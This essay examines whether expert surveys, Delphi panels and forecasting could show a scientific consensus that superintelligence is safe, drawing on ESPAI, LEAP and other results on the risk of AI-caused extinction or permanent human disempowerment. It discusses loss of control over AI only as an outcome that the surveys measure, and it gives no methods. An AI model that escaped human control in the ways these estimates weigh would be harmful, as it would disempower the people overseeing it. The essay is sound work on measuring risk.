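# Can expert surveys and structured elicitation show a consensus that superintelligence is safe?

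## The safety condition and the ways of asking experts

Superintelligence is an AI system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built one, but many leading AI companies say they want to within the coming decade. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could keep such a system under control. When regulators have had to make decisions amid comparable disputes and with little data, they have often used structured elicitation, meaning any fixed procedure for collecting experts' judgments, usually probabilities, and combining them. American nuclear regulators used it in the 1980s to quantify the risk of reactor accidents that had never happened.

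The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published its thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two requirements are met: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and clear support from the public. The first requirement, the consensus condition, makes expert agreement part of a policy demand. The difficulty is determining whether the condition has been met.

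*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, lists a mixed group of signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That figure shows wide support for a prohibition, but it cannot be used to estimate what scientists as a body think, because a petition gives people no way to register opposition and nobody knows how many read the text and declined to sign.

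The thirty-word statement does not specify who would decide that consensus exists. It could be a national academy, a government, a vote at a research conference, or the institute itself. The statement also does not specify the question experts would answer. "It will be done safely" could refer to the first developer or to every developer, and to any level of remaining risk that a reader finds tolerable. The statement sets no threshold separating broad consensus from a majority, and no method for counting experts. So two people could accept the condition, look at the same figures and still disagree about whether it had been met. If nine in ten scientists said yes, one reader might support lifting the prohibition, and another might object that a tenth of the field still expects disaster.

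At thirty words, the statement is too short to set out a procedure, and the institute intends it to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The institute did release a poll to support the public half of its demand. Hardin reports that 64% of those polled in the US said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The announcement gives no matching figure for scientists.

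### Prohibitions that end differently

A bill now before the US Congress would ban superintelligence with no consensus condition. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set its rules. Sanders and Casar include no such end for the ban in their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Landes concludes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the ban would take another act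 of Congress.

Under the bill, a board of AI specialists would give the department independent scientific and technical advice on the rules for advanced AI. The department would require firms to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary does not provide for the board to end the ban by finding that superintelligence had become safe. Under the bill as summarized, a survey showing overwhelming agreement would therefore have no legal effect and could only be used to argue for repeal.

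The bill also defines superintelligence differently from the statement. Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches humans might meet the bill's definition but not the statement's, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans. An expert could consistently call one kind of system safe and the other unsafe. The difference has little practical effect for now. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions of the bill are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

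*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the statement itself. The institute is a research organisation that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. The proposal describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, with those two countries as its first members, would govern the agreement. The proposal thus names a decision-maker and sets an exact limit on training, but it is less exact about when development could resume. Development would wait "until proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented", potentially for decades. Scientists might meet this engineering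 condition without agreeing that they had, or wrongly agree that they had met it.

### Four instruments

The statement is the only one of the three proposals that makes agreement among scientists the trigger. Researchers could plausibly look for that agreement with four methods, each of which yields a different kind of result.

A one-off survey sends a fixed questionnaire once to a list of people, called the sampling frame, who answer without seeing one another's replies. The organisers then report results such as the share who said yes, the median probability estimate and the response rate. The best-known series in the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. Scher and colleagues note that in the 2023 round, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome from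 AI that outperforms humans at everything. Surveys cost little for their size and can reach thousands of people, but they collect few reasons and give every respondent equal weight, however long that person has thought about the question.

In a Delphi panel, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, a smaller group answers questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, usually with the reasons given by people at the extremes. Members can then revise their answers in the next round. The panel stops after a set number of rounds or when the answers settle. The results are a final distribution of answers, a record of how far people moved, and the arguments they gave. Many organisers also decide in advance what share of members must agree, often between 70% and 80%, for them to report a consensus.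 A Delphi study can therefore include the kind of threshold that the statement lacks, though the organisers still choose the number.

Forecasting tournaments also measure accuracy. Participants give probabilities for events that will observably happen or not happen by a given date, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A tournament produces a set of forecasts, usually a combined forecast for the whole group, and eventually a record of who was accurate. That record covers only questions that have come due, and it could never include a correct forecast that superintelligence will cause human extinction, because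 no one would be alive to score it.

Performance-weighted judgment combines experts' estimates into one, weighting each expert by their record of accuracy. In the best-known version, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft, experts first give ranges as answers to calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts get more weight on the question that matters if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Suppose three experts put the risk from some technology at 1%, 5% and 40%, and their results on the calibration questions earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.1%, where equal weights would have given 15.3%. The experts disagree as much as they did before, but a reader who sees only the 6.1% cannot tell whether they agreed.

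### Median, mean and spread

Any summary of expert opinion has the same problem, and it is especially clear in estimates of extreme risks. Suppose nine experts estimate the probability that superintelligence would lead to human extinction at 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%.

The median, or middle answer, is 3%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by nine (162 ÷ 9), or 18%, which is six times the median. Seven of the nine experts gave a figure below the mean, and none was near it. Two experts' answers account for most of the gap. If the expert who said 90% had said 10%, the mean would fall to about 9% and the median would stay at 3%.

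Both figures are legitimate summaries. The median is the middle expert's answer and is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean suits someone who must act and who thinks each of the nine experts is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-nine chance that the true risk is 90% should affect the decision. If a rule allowed development only below a 5% risk, this panel's median would meet it and its mean would be far over the limit, so anyone who chose the summary after seeing the answers would also be choosing whether development was allowed.

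Consensus depends more on the spread of answers than on their centre. The usual measure of spread is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. Here it runs from 1% to 10%, though conventions for calculating it in small groups differ slightly. A second panel could have the same median of 3% with all nine answers between 2% and 4%, and only that panel would appear to agree. The interquartile range also leaves out the experts at 50% and 90%, who may be the ones a government most needs to hear from on a question about extinction.

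A yes-or-no question records none of this. If the nine experts each called superintelligence "safe" when they put the risk below 5%, five would say yes. If the threshold were 20%, seven would say yes, even though their estimates of the risk were the same.

### One survey and three claims

To illustrate these problems, suppose the organisers of a survey ask 20,000 AI researchers whether they agree with one proposition, that superintelligence can be developed safely. They receive 2,400 answers, a response rate of 12%, and 2,160 of the respondents (90%) agree. A newspaper then reports that nine in ten experts say superintelligence is safe. The organisers' arithmetic is correct, and someone who wanted to end a prohibition would certainly cite their survey.

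The headline could support three separate claims: that most experts say superintelligence is safe, that the experts who have examined the evidence agree it is safe, and that superintelligence is in fact safe.

People easily switch between requiring safety and requiring a scientific consensus on it, and the statement's own supporters do this. The statement's text makes the end of the prohibition depend on consensus. In the announcement, Hardin described the prohibition as lasting "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", without requiring scientists to agree that it is. Russell, in a comment that Hardin quotes, calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". These are different tests, since a technology could have adequate safety measures while researchers still argued about them.

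A survey measures what most of the experts who replied say. To learn whether people who have examined the evidence agree, the organisers would also need to know which respondents had examined it, because the overall percentage can be badly misleading. Suppose that 300 of the 2,400 respondents have studied how to control very capable AI systems, and only 90 of them agree with the proposition. Of the other 2,100, who work on other things, 2,070 agree. The overall figure is still 90% (2,160 of 2,400), yet 70% of the people who have looked most closely say no. The overall figure could also be 90% if most of those 300 agreed. "Scientific consensus" ordinarily means agreement among people who know the evidence, so the consensus condition requires a separate result for that group.

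Whether superintelligence is safe depends on how the system behaves, and expert agreement does not change that. Agreement can still be evidence about safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the experts know and how independently they learned it.

Each later section tests one step of the example survey. These steps include the wording of the proposition (the researchers agreed that superintelligence "can be" developed safely, but the statement requires that it "will be"), the choice of the 20,000, and the failure of 17,600 of them to reply. Others concern what might happen if the respondents could argue with one another, whether some of them deserve more weight, and whether all of them answered sincerely. The discussion starts with real surveys, whose answers vary much more than 90% agreement would suggest.

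## How far apart expert estimates of AI risk are

Expert estimates of the risk from advanced AI range from exactly zero to 100%. AI Impacts began asking AI researchers for numerical estimates in 2016, and other organisations have since put similar questions to professional forecasters and people who work on AI safety. Most of the questions concern human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good.

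The largest recent set of estimates comes from the fourth round of ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent put a 10% chance on future AI advances causing extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked the question in two other wordings, and the mean across all three was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, attributes the 1,489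 answers to a single question, but Portfolio's account is fuller.

A newer set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same kinds of people repeatedly. Its members are AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026, in which members estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of the catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in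 the rapid one.

Merging those two medians into one estimate requires knowing how likely the experts think rapid progress is. An earlier LEAP result does not give that probability, because it is a forecast of panel members' answers. In the corrected wording of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* report, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute had first presented the 23% as a probability, and it changed the wording after a reader objected. The reader was right, because an expert who feels sure that rapid progress will not happen could still expect 23% of colleagues to think it had.

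In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. The question did not name AI as the cause, so the figures also include risks such as nuclear war.

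*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round of ESPAI, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from the 1,321 answers to the survey's question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk from several threats to humanity and debated them. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

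| Who answered | When | Answers | Outcome and time span | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | – | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | Middle half 14% to 50%, full range 5% to 95% |
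| Published AI researchers, ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,489 over three wordings | Extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% on the general wording | 18.2% over three wordings, 18.3% on the general one | Middle half 1% to 25% |
| Published AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% | 38% gave at least 10% on a related question |
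| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | 169 took part | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | – | 5th to 95th percentile: about one in a million to 37% |

The groups' estimates cover different outcomes, so their medians alone are not enough to rank them. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a lower threshold than extinction, and disempowerment can happen without anyone dying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, counts much smaller disasters as catastrophic, so its figures are hard to compare with the others.

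### The spread inside each group

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads the ESPAI 2024 quartiles off a chart as 1%, 10% and 25%. So about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Portfolio's figures fit that reading, with 51% giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. If two of these researchers were picked at random, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance (2 × 0.25 × 0.25) that one came from the lowest quarter and the other from the highest, in which case their estimates would differ by a factor of 25 or more.

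Hanania, a commentator and not an AI researcher, concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. That is a good argument for research funding, and 72% of the ESPAI respondents did favour more work on AI safety, but it is less useful for the consensus condition. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 25% might both support a bigger safety budget but disagree completely about whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

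Hanania also describes a chart from 2022 of expert estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The estimates run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many experts answered between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%. The experts disagreed even about the risk's order of magnitude. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots the 1,321 answers from ESPAI 2023 in the same way and also finds that human judgments diverge widely.

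The safety leaders also disagree, but their estimates are generally higher. The lowest was 5%, and nine of the 59 leaders gave 70% or more. The middle half of their estimates runs from 14% to 50%, so even a leader at the bottom of that range gave a higher estimate than the median ESPAI researcher. Half of the leaders gave 25% or more, compared with only about a quarter of the ESPAI researchers. Some of the gap must come from the questions, since the leaders were estimating risk from every cause. Much of it probably comes from who becomes a safety leader, because people rarely make a career of reducing a risk they consider tiny.

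Recruitment can shift the estimates even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from ESPAI, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between that audience and the ESPAI researchers partly to self-selection. The changed wording and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed.

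The persuasion tournament produced the widest spread. Seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the other experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile was about 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the 95th percentile was 37%, almost 400,000 times as high. Some of that gap may mean little, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand, and a forecaster who means "almost certainly not" could write down either. But a forecaster who said one in a million and one who said 37% cannot both be roughly right.

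The institute's summary of the 2026 LEAP round gives medians for the catastrophe question but no quartiles. An earlier paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), analyzed the variation across all the panel's expert forecasts and attributed roughly half to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that two experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. One centres the forecast on 10% and the other on 30%, each with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two centres each lie 10 points from their midpoint of 20%, so the variance between the experts is also 100, and the total is 200. If both experts became completely certain of their own central figures, the half of the variance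 that comes from their disagreement would remain.

LEAP experts can disagree this widely even about events that outsiders could check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. In a 2025 round, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

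The panelists' written reasons from 2026 help explain why they disagree about catastrophe. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad an AI disaster would get. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. This disagreement is mainly about politics, so two experts who agree on how controllable AI systems are could still give very different estimates because only one trusts governments to react in time.

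Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in ESPAI, as its organisers acknowledge, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its invitees. Several have given their own estimates in public. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he calls absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of video interviews by the non-profit group Palisade Research, as SMARTmania reports. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade alone. These statements show that alarm exists inside the companies, but not how common it is. Palisade found its speakers through personal contacts,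 people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented.

### Why the median hides this

In its ESPAI surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine AI that outperforms humans at every task and to say how likely its long-run effect was to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the questions in the three rounds as identical, so changes in wording are unlikely to have hidden a shift in the median. But the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

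The median can stay the same even when many answers change a lot, because it depends only on the middle of the ranking. Suppose 100 researchers give round numbers, with 30 saying 1%, 22 saying 5% and 48 saying 10%. The 50th and 51st answers in order of size are both 5%, so the median is 5%, and the mean is 6.2%. If all 48 researchers who said 10% change their answer to 90%, the mean rises to 44.6% but the median is still 5%.

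The habit of choosing round numbers can also make the median jump. If only three researchers in the original 100 moved from 5% to 10%, there would be 51 answers of 10%, and the median would double to 10%. The mean would rise from 6.2% to 6.35%.

Between the last two rounds of ESPAI, the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the pooled answers for 2024, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median had barely reached that figure. Researchers may well have become more worried over the year, but the doubled median is a poor measure of how much.

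In ESPAI 2024, half of researchers gave estimates between 1% and 25%, a quarter gave lower estimates, and a quarter gave higher ones. A government testing for consensus would learn far more from this spread than from the single figure of 10%.

### No agreement that the risk is negligible

The groups in the table differ, but none of them has a consensus that the risk is negligible. Half of the ESPAI 2024 respondents put it at 10% or more, and no safety leader put it below 5%. The median LEAP expert sees a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 even if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI.

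The superforecasters of 2022 come closest to an exception. Their median was 0.38%, or about one chance in 260, and a few people in the tournament considered the risk nil. But in a world of about eight billion people, 0.38% corresponds to some 30 million expected deaths, and regulators do not usually dismiss a hazard of that size as too small. The smallest median in LEAP is lower, at 0.08%, but it covers only the years to 2030 and only the slow world.

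No group of AI researchers or forecasters in the table agrees that advanced AI will probably end in disaster, either. At least a quarter of the ESPAI respondents think the chance is 1% or less. Even among the safety leaders, the median estimate is 25%, so most of them expect humanity to avoid both extinction and permanent disempowerment this century.

University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) answers that the survey "suggests not", which appears to contradict the ESPAI results. But a question about the greatest worry allows only one answer, and a researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about something already happening. When AI Impacts asked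 ESPAI respondents about the next thirty years, 83% called the spread of false information through AI a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half of the same population gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The London survey is therefore good evidence that most researchers have other priorities, but it does little to show that they consider the extreme risk negligible.

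Researchers who believe the risk is real also disagree about policy. AI Impacts asked in 2024 what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have shifted further by November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because preferring a slower pace to a faster one is different from endorsing a slowdown or a halt.

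### Estimates of the future are not verdicts on a method

The organisers listed in the table asked how likely a disaster is, not whether superintelligence built by a stated method would be safe. Each answer combines a respondent's beliefs about whether anyone will build very capable AI, how they will build it, whether governments will intervene, and what will happen then.

Two researchers can give the same estimate of overall risk but disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Suppose one thinks there is a 20% chance that anybody builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Another is certain that somebody will build it and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so the overall risk is also 10%. Their answers would look identical in a table of results. But if a company announced that it was ready to build superintelligence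 tomorrow, the first researcher would expect a 50% chance of catastrophe and the second a 10% chance.

Estimates also depend on expectations about policy. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters are surely assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 2% because she expects an effective prohibition, and would say 40% without one. A campaigner who cited her 2% as a reason to lift the prohibition would be misusing the estimate, because it assumes the prohibition is in place.

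The LEAP question about the rapid world comes nearest to removing these complications, because respondents answer it assuming a stated level of AI capability by 2030. The median estimate for 2100 then rises from 2% to 10%, which shows how much an ordinary forecast can depend on assumptions about progress. But the question specifies only what the systems can do, not how developers trained them, what tests they passed or who controls them. A researcher might put the risk at 30% with today's training methods and at 1% with some future method that let engineers verify a system's goals. The consensus condition concerns the second kind of judgment, which a general estimate of AI risk does not provide.

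The ESPAI results can still serve as a check on the example survey, in which 90% of respondents agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. Suppose AI Impacts had turned its 2024 answers into a yes-or-no result by counting as a "yes" everyone who put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, 49% of respondents would have counted as a "yes", and with a cutoff of 25%, 74% would have. To reach 90%, AI Impacts would have had to count some estimates of 25% or more as "safe".

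So if the example survey had drawn on the same kind of researchers, its 90% would need an explanation. Opinion might have changed a lot since 2024, perhaps because of an advance in controlling AI systems. The worried researchers might have ignored the invitation. Or the respondents might have taken "can be developed safely" to mean that at least one safe method exists, which a person could believe while expecting companies to use an unsafe one.

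## Writing a question whose answer means "safe"

Researchers who agree that superintelligence "can be developed safely" may mean quite different things. A question is less ambiguous if it specifies the conditions, the outcome that counts as unsafe, the time period, the comparison and the form of the answer. ESPAI gives the best evidence of how much these choices matter, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the same question.

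### Assuming that somebody builds it

An estimate of overall risk combines the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with the danger if they do. The consensus condition concerns only the danger, so the question should tell respondents to assume that somebody builds it.

A survey has to ask each respondent directly for the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, because organisers cannot work it out afterwards from group averages. Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 25% chance of catastrophe if so, while another gives 100% and 5%. Both put the overall risk at 5%, and their average chance that somebody builds it is 60%. Dividing 5% by 60% gives a conditional risk of 8.3%, but the average of their two conditional estimates is 15%. If superintelligence counted as safe when the conditional risk was below 10%, it would be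 safe by the first figure but not by the second.

ESPAI's question about an "extremely bad" long-run effect is conditional in this way. Respondents assume "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists, meaning unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. But HLMI doesn't have to be as capable as superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Many respondents may therefore have pictured decades of machines only somewhat better than people.

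The conditional answers are also hard to reconcile with the unconditional ones. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 9%, but the mean chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similar loss of power was 16.2%, without assuming that HLMI would exist. Assuming that a dangerous technology exists should raise the estimate of its harm or leave it unchanged. If both averages were right, at least 7 of the 16.2 percentage points would have to come from AI that falls short of HLMI. A likelier explanation is the layout of the questions. Respondents split 100% among five outcomes on the conditional question but gave the probability of a single outcome on the other. Some may also have counted a loss of human power as "on balance bad" rather than extremely bad.

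A condition can also mislead because experts may infer other facts from it. An expert asked to assume that somebody builds superintelligence by 2035 may reason that this could happen only if companies raced and governments did not intervene. She would then estimate a higher risk than she would for the same system built slowly under supervision. To prevent this, the drafter has to specify how the developer builds the system.

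### Which outcome counts as unsafe

Each ESPAI respondent in 2023 received one of three questions about extinction, and nearly all also answered the conditional question. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

| Outcome in ESPAI 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
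| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI, assumed to exist, has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The question about control produced the highest estimates, which is inconsistent. Any disaster that follows from people losing control of AI is also a disaster that AI advances cause, so it cannot be more probable than the broader category. But the control question's median was twice that of the question about AI advances, and its mean was 3.2 points higher. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it, and the medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. People often find an event more probable once somebody describes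 a way it could happen, so a drafter could raise or lower estimates by describing or omitting ways superintelligence might go wrong.

A question only about control would miss half of the consensus condition, which requires superintelligence to be safe as well as controllable. A dictator might have perfect control of a superintelligence and use it to kill millions of people. Every respondent should therefore see a question that names both loss of control and deliberate misuse.

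Whoever writes the question must also choose how bad an outcome has to be to count as unsafe. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much probability respondents assigned to literal extinction and how much to other terrible futures. Some respondents wrote that they had other risks in mind. A newspaper that reports the median as "a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore describing a narrower outcome than the survey asked about.

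The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is more exact. Its example of a catastrophic outcome is more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years, in a business-as-usual scenario. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. But a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, and because either deaths or losses count, an expert who expected an expensive software failure could give the same answer as one who expected mass death. The figures are therefore of little use for judging extreme risk.

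### Over what period

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general extinction question lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. The change may be small because most researchers who expect a disaster expect it within a century, or because respondents paid little attention to the time limit. In the second case, a question about the next ten years might have produced similar answers.

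A deadline in calendar years can also make answers reflect when respondents expect superintelligence more than how safe they think it would be. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2095, and thinks it would probably be lethal within a decade, could honestly give a low risk for the years to 2100. Researchers' forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are also very sensitive to how the question is worded.

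AI Impacts has asked about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. The HLMI question is about every task, and the "full automation of labor" question is about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. But Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. The first survey, in 2016, also had a large gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents put full automation 122 years away, over seventy years later than HLMI. In the 2024 edition the dates were 2042 and 2098, Portfolio reports, and the organisers still could not explain the 56-year gap.

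Several things could explain why respondents gave a later date for full automation than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. They most often named computer and mathematical work, which presumably includes their own. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give a later date for full automation. Some may also have imagined robots when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignored the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

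A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, took the two dates literally and wondered whether researchers expect to build AI that beats people at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Few researchers can believe this, since those systems would also be better at AI research. It seems more likely that they never compared the two questions. Most of them could not have, because only 774 answered the question about occupations.

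The choice between the two dates also affects what readers learn. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked twenty articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the earlier one, and the other gave both.

A gap of 69 years matters for a safety question because safety research could continue throughout it. A respondent who pictures superintelligence in 2116 may assume that somebody will have solved the control problem by then. The drafter can avoid much of this problem by stating when development takes place and by starting the question's time period on the day the developer switches the system on.

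### Compared with what

In ESPAI 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. An advocate of superintelligence could easily present the 68% as a two-thirds majority for safety, even though many of those respondents saw a substantial risk of catastrophe.

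Someone might put 25% on an extremely good outcome, 40% on a fairly good one, 20% on a neutral one, 5% on a fairly bad one and 10% on an extremely bad one. This person counts as an optimist because they put 65% on good outcomes and only 15% on bad ones, yet they also see a 10% chance of something like extinction. Good outcomes being more likely than bad ones doesn't make superintelligence safe, just as an aircraft isn't safe merely because it is more likely to land than to crash.

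Without the optimists who gave 5% or more, the 68% falls to about 35% of all respondents. Questions about general optimism have the same weakness. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". The professors did not have to say how much risk their optimism allowed for.

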